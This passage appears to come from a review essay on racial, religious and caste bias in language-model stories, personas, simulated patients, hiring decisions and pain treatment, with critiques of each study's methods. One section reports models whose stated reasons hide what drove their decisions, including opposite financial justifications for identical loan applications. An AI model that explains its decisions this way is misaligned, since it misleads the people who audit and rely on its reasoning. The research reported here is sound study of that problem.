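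This is also a partial repeat of the original experiment on a later model. Nguyen and colleagues consider 1.4 percent close to the 1.8 percent in the 2023 stories and conclude that the change of model mattered little. But the 1.8 percent includes neutral stories, which the new experiment left out. Among stories with a power difference, the older rate was 3.6 percent, so the newer model produced foreign subordinates less than half as often. The wording also changed from "American" to "from the United States", and the researchers didn't repeat the analysis of racially distinctive names.

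### Wealth without favour

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 much more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and named a situation, such as a job interview. The models chose everything else. Three language models then read each of the roughly 650,000 stories and recorded the character's other traits.

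The researchers looked for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often, which they measured by lift:

lift = (share of characters with trait B among those given trait A) ÷ (share with trait B among all characters)

They kept pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in Britain then rated whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. About 15 percent of the pairs qualified, and every model produced between 20 and 45 of them.

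Lift compares a model with its own average, not with society. In an invented example, 1 percent of a model's characters are Jewish, but 3 percent of its rich characters are. The lift is 3, although 97 percent of the rich characters aren't Jewish. If 2 percent of a real population and 6 percent of its rich members were Jewish, the real lift would also be 3, and the model would mirror it. If the real figures were 2 and 3 percent, the real lift would be 1.5, and the model would amplify it. The panel also gave their impressions of whether each pattern was common in real data, but these can't replace the actual rates.

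Jewish characters are hard to place in a single ranking. In 10 of the 23 models, asking for a rich character made the character at least twice as likely to be Jewish, and in 12 a Jewish character was at least twice as likely to work in finance. By income alone, Jewish people would rank near the top in these models, yet the British panel judged both associations harmful. *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) proposes a checklist for antisemitism in language models that includes both the "seemingly benign" idea of Jewish financial success and the myth that Jewish citizens are disloyal to their own countries. A group can be portrayed as wealthy and still be treated as outsiders, so a researcher who measured only income would mistake an old prejudice for favour.

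The hierarchies in *StereoTales* also changed with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories from English prompts tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries. Harmful associations with Christians in English seemed to come from stories about working-class Latin American immigrants, so an association that looks religious may really be about ethnicity.

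### Caste

India's caste system offers a test with a different hierarchy. People are born into ranked groups called castes, which the government sorts into broad categories for affirmative action. Scheduled Castes include Dalits, who are at the bottom of the traditional order. Scheduled Tribes are communities outside that order, Other Backward Classes are disadvantaged castes in the middle, and everyone else belongs to the General castes.

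Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked it to mention caste where relevant. They compared the castes in the stories with each state's population, so the study measures how often each caste appears, not which characters hold power over others.

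With a plain prompt, General castes exceeded their population share in every state. The excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh in stories about births, and reached 57 in stories about deaths. The researchers then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one, with erratic results. When they asked for another birth story, General castes fell below their population share in Rajasthan and Odisha, but a large excess remained in Uttar Pradesh.

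Seth and colleagues suspect a winner-take-all effect, in which even a small lead in the training text is enough for the dominant group to fill nearly all the stories. They point to religion, where Hindus displaced Muslims, who are 14 percent of Indians and the subject of plenty of digitised text. But nobody outside the company knows what share of the training data that text makes up. If 95 percent of the training text about Indian weddings described Hindu ones, a model could make nearly all its weddings Hindu without amplifying the imbalance.

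GPT-4 Turbo wrote about marriages between castes far more often than they occur in India, where many families still consider them taboo. The most likely explanation is that the model picks each partner's caste without regard to the other's. The share of mixed couples would then be the sum of p × (1 − p) over the groups, where p is a group's share. For example, hypothetical shares of 30, 45 and 25 percent would give 64.5 percent mixed marriages. The rates in the stories were close to what this formula predicts for each state, so the model may have weakened a real barrier because it failed to represent the taboo.

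Other studies of caste measure judgements and associations instead of population shares. *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, both now very old, preferred the stereotypical version of a sentence about caste in 63 to 79 percent of cases. *FairI Tales* (2025) reports that models' judgements went against Dalit and Chamar people and in favour of Brahmins and Iyengars, two high-ranking groups. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports a similar bias towards dominant castes in DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. The biases in all three studies follow the traditional caste ranking, but without a measure of how Indians judge the same cases, the results can't show whether the models are more prejudiced than people.

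The pattern does not hold for religion. In *FairI Tales*, the models tended to judge members of India's major religions and sects negatively and smaller groups, such as Buddhists and Jains, positively. GPT-4 Turbo's stories, however, over-represented Hindus in all four states.

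## Do the people models invent match the real population?

Designers and researchers sometimes ask a language model to invent a persona, a fictional person with a name, a job and a short life story, who can stand in for a customer, a job applicant or a patient. A persona can also have a stated ethnicity, so researchers don't have to guess race from the name. For many jobs, they can compare the personas with official statistics on the race of real workers.

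### An earlier test with image search

The method comes from research on search engines. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared the share of women in Google's image results with American labour statistics. They downloaded the top 100 pictures for each job, had three online workers label each one, and kept 45 occupations with reliable labels. The results slightly exaggerated stereotypes, so male-dominated jobs had an even larger share of men in the pictures. The results also slightly under-represented women overall. In an occupation where women held half the jobs, they would make up about 45 percent of the people in the pictures.

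Such distortions can affect what people believe. Kay and colleagues found that manipulated search results shifted people's estimates of the share of women in a job by about 7 percent on average.

Van der Linden and colleagues took three models of representation from this work. In a reality model, the output matches the labour statistics (mirroring). In a stereotype model, the output exaggerates the differences between jobs (amplification). In a balanced model, every group appears equally often, so the differences disappear. They also added general over-representation and under-representation, which can occur alongside exaggeration, and applied the scheme to race as well as gender.

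### Four models and 41 occupations

The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, all now superseded. In each request, they asked for a profile of a US worker in one of 41 occupations. The model filled in the person's name, age, gender, one or more ethnicities, salary, motivations and biography. The researchers collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, except DeepSeek, from which they collected 1,000. They report a total of over 1.5 million profiles, but these counts add up to about 1.27 million.

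The table shows how far the personas differed from American workforce data for 2023, in percentage points. A typical job for a group is one where the group's real share of workers equals its median across jobs. As before, a slope above 1 means the personas exaggerate the differences between jobs.

| Group | Average difference over 41 jobs | Difference in a typical job | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | 2.13 |
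| Black | −9 | −10.8 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | 1.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | 3.10 |

The averages give every occupation equal weight, so a few extreme results in small occupations can have a large effect. The Asian share of Mistral's biologists was 87 percentage points above the real share, and the Asian share of DeepSeek's librarians was 82 points above. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had about 118,000 biological scientists and 146,000 librarians in 2023, compared with 2 million cooks.

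The Asian excess is much smaller in a typical job, where it comes from Gemini, whose Asian share was 12.6 points too high. The shares from GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral were each 3 to 4 points too low. For DeepSeek and Mistral, this shortfall depends on the statistical method. The main analysis gives less weight to unusual occupations, while a plain regression that counts them fully implies a small Asian excess for DeepSeek and Mistral. These models therefore heavily over-represented Asian workers in certain jobs, but not clearly across the workforce.

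Not every overrepresentation exaggerated a real pattern. DeepSeek made most of its librarians Asian, but Asian people held 5.5 percent of librarian jobs in 2023, slightly less than their 6.9 percent share of all jobs.

### One kind of person per job

The "modal worker" in the study's title is the most common kind of person in a job. In the median occupation, DeepSeek gave 97 percent of its personas the same racial label. The figures were 86 percent for Mistral, 79 percent for GPT-4 and 62 percent for Gemini.

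Housekeepers are the clearest example. Hispanic people held 51.9 percent of these jobs in 2023, but Gemini made 99.9 percent of its housekeepers Hispanic. The excess was about 48 points across all four models. Hispanic people held 18.8 percent of all American jobs, so they were over-represented by 33 points among real housekeepers and by 81 points among the housekeeper personas. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a gap ratio of about 2.5, which is strong amplification.

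A model could produce this result even if it had learned the correct percentages. If it always chose the most likely group for a housekeeper, a group with just over half of the real jobs would get all of the invented ones. But this can't explain the biologists Mistral invented, because the model reversed which group held the majority. About 85 percent of real biological scientists are White and 10 percent are Asian, while about 97 percent of Mistral's were Asian.

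Van der Linden and colleagues also measured the variety of personas within each job, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each group's share, and the sum covers the four groups. Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same label, 1 if two groups have half each, and 2 if all four groups have equal shares. Real jobs averaged about 1.3. Gemini came close, at 1.26, while the other models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83.

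Gemini's personas were about as racially mixed as real workers, but the groups appeared in the wrong proportions. In a typical job, the White share of its personas was 44.3 percentage points below the official figure, the largest shortfall of the four models.

### Why the low slope for Black workers means erasure

The slope of 0.11 for Black workers could look like good news, but near-erasure also produces a low slope.

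The study's published coefficients show that near-erasure is what happened. They describe a curve:

log-odds of the Black share in personas = −5.81 + 21.21 × (real share − 0.111)

The figure 0.111 means that 11.1 percent of workers in a typical job are Black. The table shows the curve's predictions for jobs with different real shares.

| Real Black share of the job | Predicted Black share of personas |
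|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 11% (typical job) | 0.3% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 33% (bus drivers) | 24% |
| 36% (security guards) | 38% |

As the real share of Black workers in a job rises from 5 to 20 percent, their share among the personas rises by only about 2 points, because the models produced almost no Black workers in those jobs. Above 20 percent, the persona share rises steeply, and Black personas appear mainly in a few stereotyped roles, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's case.

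The models underrepresent White workers by more percentage points, but the shortfall for Black workers is far larger relative to their real share. In a typical job, the White share falls from 78.6 percent of real workers to about 47 percent of the workers the models invent, a drop of roughly two-fifths. The Black share falls from 11.1 to 0.3 percent, a drop of 97 percent. The Black shortfall is nearly the same in all four models, between 10.6 and 11.1 points.

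Van der Linden and colleagues take such similarities between models from different companies and countries as a sign of shared causes, such as overlapping training text. That is plausible, but all the personas came from one prompt template, and the researchers acknowledge that the models might share a reaction to its wording.

### How much of the White shortfall is real?

The labour statistics and the personas count Hispanic people differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* explains that the agency treats race and Hispanic ethnicity as separate questions. Most of its tables count a White Hispanic worker in both the White and the Hispanic columns. The models usually gave each persona one label, so a Hispanic persona was normally not counted as White.

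The effect is large because 89 percent of Hispanic people in the labour force are White. The table gives the official shares for 2023 and the share of workers who are White but not Hispanic. This last share comes from official counts for all workers, but for the two occupations it is an estimate that assumes 89 percent of Hispanic workers in each are White.

| Workers | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Total of the four | White and not Hispanic |
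|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 76.5% | 12.8% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 115.0% | 59.8% |
| Cooks | 69.1% | 17.2% | 7.0% | 39.6% | 132.9% | about 34% |
| Housekeepers | 74.0% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 51.9% | 146.3% | about 28% |

Suppose a model's personas matched the American workforce perfectly, but all the Hispanic personas were labeled only "Hispanic", with no separate race. White people would make up 59.8 percent of the personas but 76.5 percent of the workforce in the official figures, so the comparison would show a false White shortfall of 16.7 points.

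The overlap may be somewhat smaller in the 41 occupations. The four average differences would add up to zero if both sets of figures added up to 100 percent, but they add up to −11 points. After allowing for workers in groups the study left out, such as Native Americans, this implies that Hispanic workers average about 15 percent of all workers in these occupations, and White Hispanic workers about 13 percent.

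So roughly 13 to 17 points of the 31-point White shortfall probably come from the mismatch in categories, leaving a real shortfall of 14 to 18 points. The correction matters most for DeepSeek, where it would remove most or nearly all of the 17.7-point White shortfall in a typical job. Gemini's 44.3-point shortfall would remain large.

The other main results hardly change. The official Hispanic share already includes Hispanic people of every race, so the 17-point Hispanic excess stays the same. Only about 5 percent of Hispanic workers are Black, so the correction reduces the average Black shortfall by less than one percentage point.

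The mismatch has a greater effect on another of the study's results, the apparent absence of multi-race people. Van der Linden and colleagues added up the four official shares for each job and treated anything above 100 percent as the share of multi-race workers. For cooks, this gives 33 percent. Almost none of the models' cooks had more than one label, so the study reports a 33-point gap. Across occupations, it reports gaps of 10 to 40 points and describes them as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity.

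This calculation can't measure mixed race. The Bureau counts people who report two or more races separately from its White, Black and Asian groups, so they don't contribute to the excess above 100 percent. That excess comes from counting Hispanic workers twice. The study acknowledges in an appendix that the figure mostly reflects this overlap.

People of two or more races made up about 2.3 percent of American workers in 2023. Fewer than 1 percent of the personas had more than one label, so the overall shortfall of mixed-race workers is between 1.3 and 2.3 points. The models may still have left out nearly all mixed-race workers, but the shortfall is far smaller than the reported 10 to 40 points.

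### Why did the story study find too many White characters?

Shieh and colleagues found that White characters were over-represented in stories by five models from 2023, while van der Linden and colleagues found too few White personas. The findings differ partly because the studies used different population figures for comparison. The story study used a census figure of about 59 percent White, which excludes White Hispanic people, while the persona study used labour figures that include them. The table compares both sets of results with both population figures.

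| Output | White share | Compared with the census (about 59%) | Compared with the labour figure for a typical job (78.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about work | about 79% | +20 points | about 0 |
| Personas in a typical job | about 47% | −12 points | −32 points |

The White excess in the stories disappears when they are compared with the labour figure, and the White shortfall in the personas shrinks to 12 points when they are compared with the census. But changing the reference can't explain the 32-point difference between the stories and the personas.

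Some of that difference may come from how the researchers identified race. The personas stated an ethnicity, while the story study estimated race from first names. Suppose a model invents an Asian engineer called Sarah Chen. The persona study would count her as Asian, but if a story called her only Sarah, the story study would count her as mostly White. If models often give Asian, Black or Hispanic characters common English first names, estimating race from first names will make their output look Whiter than using stated ethnicities would.

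Asking for an ethnicity could also change what the model writes. A model post-trained to show diversity may do so when it fills in an ethnicity field, but not when it chooses a first name for a story. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that such training explains some of Gemini's results, though they didn't test this.

The persona study also included newer models, and developers may have changed how models portray race after 2023. GPT-4 appears in both studies, but the name covers several releases. In a typical job, about 55 percent of GPT-4's personas were White, compared with 79 percent for stories about work across the five older models.

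Researchers could test the name explanation without generating anything new, because Van der Linden and colleagues published their personas with both names and ethnicities. Comparing the stated ethnicities with race estimated from the first names would show how much the estimation method alone changes the White share. Asking the newer models to write the 2023 stories would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

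### Invented patients

Medical researchers have used a similar method. In *Assessing the Potential of GPT-4* (2024), Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 invent patients with particular diseases and compared the patients' race and gender with health statistics. They also examined the model's medical advice. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a review of the field, reports that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from under-represented racial groups than for patients of European descent. Several other studies in the review found little or no racial bias, including one that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

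*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to two newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, using 18 diseases and ten versions of the prompt. It subtracts a group's share of real patients from its share of the model's invented patients and treats a difference of more than 20 points as significant. For example, if 60 percent of invented HIV patients and 40 percent of real ones were Black, the difference would be 20 points. Black people are about 12.5 percent of American residents, so they would be over-represented by 27.5 points among real patients and 47.5 points among invented ones. The gap ratio would be 1.7, which indicates amplification.

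A model can also include the right number of patients from each group but make some groups too ill. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested this with a standard eight-question depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning more severe symptoms. Four inexpensive models filled it in for 120 types of patient, each a different combination of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough presented each type in two ways, and each model answered 30 times per presentation, producing 28,800 responses.

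The models were instructed to give statistically likely answers for each type of person in the United States, so real population figures are a natural comparison. Keough calculated these figures from a national health survey. The comparisons by race leave out transgender personas because the survey doesn't record gender identity.

In the survey, White adults scored 0.755 points higher than Asian adults, and Black adults scored 0.330 points higher than White adults. The table shows the corresponding gaps in the models' answers, with each gap ratio in brackets.

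| Source | White minus Asian | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|
| National survey | 0.755 | +0.330 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.403 (0.53) | +0.217 (0.66) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.708 (0.94) | +0.214 (0.65) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.447 (1.92) | −0.394 (−1.19) |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.736 (2.30) | −0.558 (−1.69) |

Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 amplified the real gap between White and Asian patients but reversed the gap between Black and White patients on the same questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini dampened both gaps. DeepSeek-V3 roughly mirrored the gap between White and Asian patients and dampened the one between Black and White patients.

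Two of the four models gave Black patients higher scores than White patients, and two gave them lower scores. The average gap across the models was −0.131, with a margin of error that included zero, so someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the models treated the two groups alike.

The real gaps are small on a 24-point scale, so the exact ratios should be treated with caution. The survey's Asian figures also start in 2011, while its White figures start in 2005. Using the same years for both groups raises the real gap between White and Asian adults to 0.840 points and changes the four ratios to 0.48, 0.84, 1.72 and 2.07. DeepSeek-V3's result then looks more like mild dampening, but the conclusions about the other models don't change.

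The simulated scores were also far too high for every group. White adults averaged 2.91 in the survey and about 7.15 in the simulations, while Asian adults averaged 2.16 and about 6.08. Part of this excess could arise because interviewers asked the survey questions aloud, and people may admit to fewer symptoms that way. If this lowered every group's survey score by the same amount, it would not change the differences between groups.

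It would not cancel out in a ratio. The average gap between White and Asian patients grew from 0.755 to 1.07 points, which is amplification, but the ratio of White to Asian patients' scores fell from 1.35 to 1.18, which is dampening.

These distortions aren't visible in a single patient. Keough checked every case with a score of 10 or more against a diagnostic rule that requires a significant level of low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3 percent passed. A single Hispanic housekeeper is also a believable persona, and the distortion appears only when nearly all of 10,000 housekeepers are Hispanic.

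This is a problem for anyone who uses invented patients to test another system for racial bias. Patients pooled from these four models would show almost no difference in depression between Black and White people. An auditor might take that as evidence of equality, when the invented patients had failed to reproduce the real difference.

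## Whom do models favour when they judge applicants and patients?

Researchers have measured racial bias in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered over 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They gave half the résumés distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively Black names, such as Jamal Jones. They assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain a racial gap in the replies.

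Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A White name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé brought White applicants nearly 30 percent more callbacks, while the gain for Black applicants was smaller.

A much larger experiment found a smaller gap. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent over 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's largest companies. The companies contacted 24 percent of all applicants, and Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which implies rates of about 25 percent for White names and 23 percent for Black names. This gap is about two-thirds of the earlier one in percentage points, but because far more applicants heard back, the relative gap shrank much more, from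 50 percent more callbacks for White names to about 9 percent more.

Discrimination also varied widely among the companies, and the 20% that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A model with a 2-point gap would therefore be fairer than some of these companies and less fair than others.

### The same test on 14 models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had language models decide, yes or no, whether to offer job applicants a phone interview. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. Each model saw one applicant at a time.

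GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often, nearly the same as the 2.1-point gap among large employers. Gao and colleagues compare the model's gap with an adjusted human figure of 1.6 points, which would suggest mild amplification. However, GPT-3.5 accepted 91 percent of applicants, while the companies contacted 24 percent. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this difference, the model's gap is more than twice the human one.

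Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured White names. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. The median gap favoured Black names by 0.6 points, a ratio of about −0.3 to the human gap. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points, a ratio of −1.4.

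Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare versions of a model before and after post-training. Release date can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Llama 3.3 70B came out four months after Llama 3.1 8B and had almost no gap.

A model can also have a gap near zero and still respond to names. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in nearly 12 percent of pairs. It favoured the White name in 1,382 of those pairs and the Black name in 1,421, so the differences almost cancelled out.

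### Audits that disagree

Other audits have had mixed results from the start. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had models make yes-or-no decisions about people in short scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists that study and a 2024 hiring audit by Gaebler and colleagues among those that found favouritism towards women and minorities. It also lists several that presented models with one applicant at a time and found penalties for minorities.

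Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe two more conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ranked résumés using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text, and found that the rankings favoured White names in 85 percent of comparisons. An and colleagues (2025) had models score over 360,000 résumés, and the models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones.

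More recently, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details about the employer to the prompt. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for factors that influence models' decisions but are missing from their stated reasons. The table compares the hiring results.

| Audit | Models | Racial cue | Task | Group favoured | Size of gap |
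|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Name | Yes or no, one applicant | White | 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 | Name | Yes or no, one applicant | Black, or no clear gap | 0.1 to 3.0 points |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding models | Name | Ranking résumés | White | 85% of comparisons |
| An and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and others | Name | Scoring one résumé | Black women up, Black men down | 1 to 2% |
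| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models | Name or college | Yes or no, one résumé with employer details | Black | Up to 12 points |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Seven models | Mostly names | Yes or no, with reasons | Black, in five models | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi, inclusive advert | Gemma 3 | Stated race | Matching a job to a person, 1 to 10 | Non-White | 2.03 on the scale |
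| Kitahara and Yamaguchi, exclusionary advert | Mistral | Stated race | Matching a job to a person, 1 to 10 | White | 1.27 on the scale |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five current models | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No reliable difference | 0.2 points for yes or no |

The sizes of these gaps are not all comparable. A 2-percentage-point gap in interview rates affects two applicants in every hundred, while a 2-point gap on a ten-point scale could affect every applicant or none, depending on the score an employer requires.

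### Employer details and instructions not to discriminate

Karvonen and Marks first used simple prompts that asked a model whether to interview a candidate and told it, in one of four wordings, not to discriminate. The racial gaps were small. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

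The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted phrases that might have encouraged the models to favour Black candidates, such as those on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back.

Every prompt behind these results contained an instruction not to discriminate, and that instruction could also have caused the preference. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested models with and without such instructions. They adapted 65 of the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues and stated each person's race and gender. GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B favoured Black people without any instruction, and still did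 when told to ignore race. The preference therefore doesn't depend on an instruction, at least in those scenarios.

Christian and Mazor also compared the models' answers with their "blind" answers, given when the text left out race and gender. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased the average distance from its blind answers from 3.85 to 4.64 on the log-odds scale. Asking what it would have decided without knowing them raised the distance to 9.24. Sending the redacted scenario to a fresh copy of the model and showing the original model the copy's answer was more effective.

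Karvonen and Marks instead changed the models' internal calculations. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for prompts about Black people and prompts about White people, and treated the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". During the hiring test, they moved every list along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, and did the same for gender. In the open models, this reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5.

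The researchers had calculated the race direction from separate, artificial scenarios, so the edit's success on real résumés suggests that the models' representation of race helped cause the gap. The edit also worked when the racial cue was an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown.

### Influences the models don't mention

The models' explanations did not reveal these preferences. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning.

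Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such hidden influences. They showed one language model 30 sample applications and asked it to suggest features that might affect a decision, such as the ethnicity a name implies or the formality of the writing. For each feature, a language model then wrote two versions of many applications, one that strengthened the feature and one that weakened or removed it. The model under test judged both versions and explained its decisions.

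The researchers dropped a feature if the explanations cited it as a reason in more than 30 percent of the pairs in which the decision changed. For the remaining features, they tested whether the changes went mostly in one direction, with a stricter threshold because they were testing many features. In one loan application, a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The explanation for one version was that the applicant's debts were too high, and the explanation for the other was that good credit outweighed them, although the finances were identical.

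Across hiring, loans and university admissions, all 21 hidden effects that the researchers counted for race and ethnicity favoured the applicant associated with a minority. This is strong evidence of a common direction, but the 21 effects are not independent. They come from six of the seven models, and some come from different versions of the same test. In hiring, for example, three are from GPT-4.1, and all three concern Black applicants or Black-sounding names.

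The method also leaves out any racial influence that a model openly cites. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned race, in one case describing an applicant called Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name", so the filter removed many of its results. The 21 effects therefore show only the direction of hidden influences, and the direction of openly cited ones could differ.

### The wording of the job advert

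Kitahara and Yamaguchi kept the candidates the same and changed the advert. They wrote 20 pairs of adverts for jobs such as software engineer. One advert in each pair promised equal opportunity and welcomed under-represented groups, while the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Six small open models rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a White, Black, Asian or Hispanic candidate. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

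| Candidate | Inclusive advert | Exclusionary advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Exclusionary wording in the advert lowered every group's score, and lowered non-White candidates' scores most. On average, non-White candidates still scored slightly higher than White ones, so the wording mostly removed an advantage, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it as a penalty. Mistral was the exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones. Gemma 3 favoured non-White candidates most, scoring them 2.03 points higher when the advert was inclusive.

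These gaps probably overstate what would happen with real applications. The prompt stated the candidate's race and said that no other background was available, so the model had almost no other information to use. It also asked whether to recommend the job to the candidate, rather than the candidate to the employer. A low score for a Black candidate could therefore mean that the model rated the person as less suitable, or that it treated the company as a poor place for a Black employee to work.

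### Ranking, scoring and choosing

An embedding-based résumé screener turns the job advert and each résumé into a list of numbers, then ranks the résumés by how closely their lists match the advert's. The name is part of the résumé, so a different name produces a slightly different list. If a résumé scores 0.801 under a White name and 0.800 under a Black one, where 1 is a perfect match, the White-named version ranks first despite the tiny difference. If this happened with 100 résumés, White names would win every comparison. The 85 percent that Wilson and Caliskan found therefore measures how consistently White names ranked higher, not the size of their advantage.

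A chat model that scores résumés one at a time might rate both versions 8 out of 10, which would hide the small difference. Post-training could also cancel the chat model's preference for White names or replace it with one for Black names. Embeddings can carry racial associations from text directly into a ranking. Lee and colleagues found one such association, between White surnames and words for superiority.

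Asking a model to choose between two résumés creates another problem, because the comparison reveals that only the names differ. The model can then declare a tie if that is allowed, but if it must pick a winner, a slight preference or the order of the résumés can decide the result.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) show that apparent discrimination can depend on how models are asked to judge candidates. They gave nine open models résumés with hints of an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background in Australia. When the models had to choose, minority candidates' selection rate was 0.39 times that of Anglo candidates. If each pair had one winner, that would mean about 28 wins to 72. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94 percent of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When the models scored résumés separately, any shared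 difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them separately but penalised some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether changing the question format could also reverse the direction of bias in five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models made decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White and other applicants remained significant after correction, and the format did not reliably change which group the models favoured.

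When these models compared four applications that were identical except for the name or a hobby, they always ranked them as tied. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as the largest racial effect.

For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap was 0.2 points against Black applicants, with a margin of error from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 points in their favour. This range excludes an average gap as large as the 2.1 points among human employers. The ranking result is less general because the researchers allowed ties, so a forced ranking might still produce a reversal. None of these audits compared embeddings, single scores and forced choices in the same models, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

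### Pain treatment

Doctors make racial distinctions too. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) review evidence that minority patients in the United States receive less pain treatment than White patients. In one study, half of the White medical students and junior doctors believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who believed these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower.

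Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations in November 2026, using six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or signalled through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. The researchers compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man with the same condition.

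In this study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction for all the tests. Six remained significant under a weaker correction applied within each model, and all six showed a higher pain rating or more opioid treatment for Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

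The evidence of equal treatment is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. In the clinician's cases, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings. For opioid offers, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in only 170 of 238 comparisons, so a meaningful disparity in treatment could have gone undetected. More opioid treatment isn't necessarily better care, since the clinician recommended a low dose in all 50 cases. Yet the share of responses that gave the White male patient a high dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent, depending on the model. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient's treatment far more than race did within any one model.

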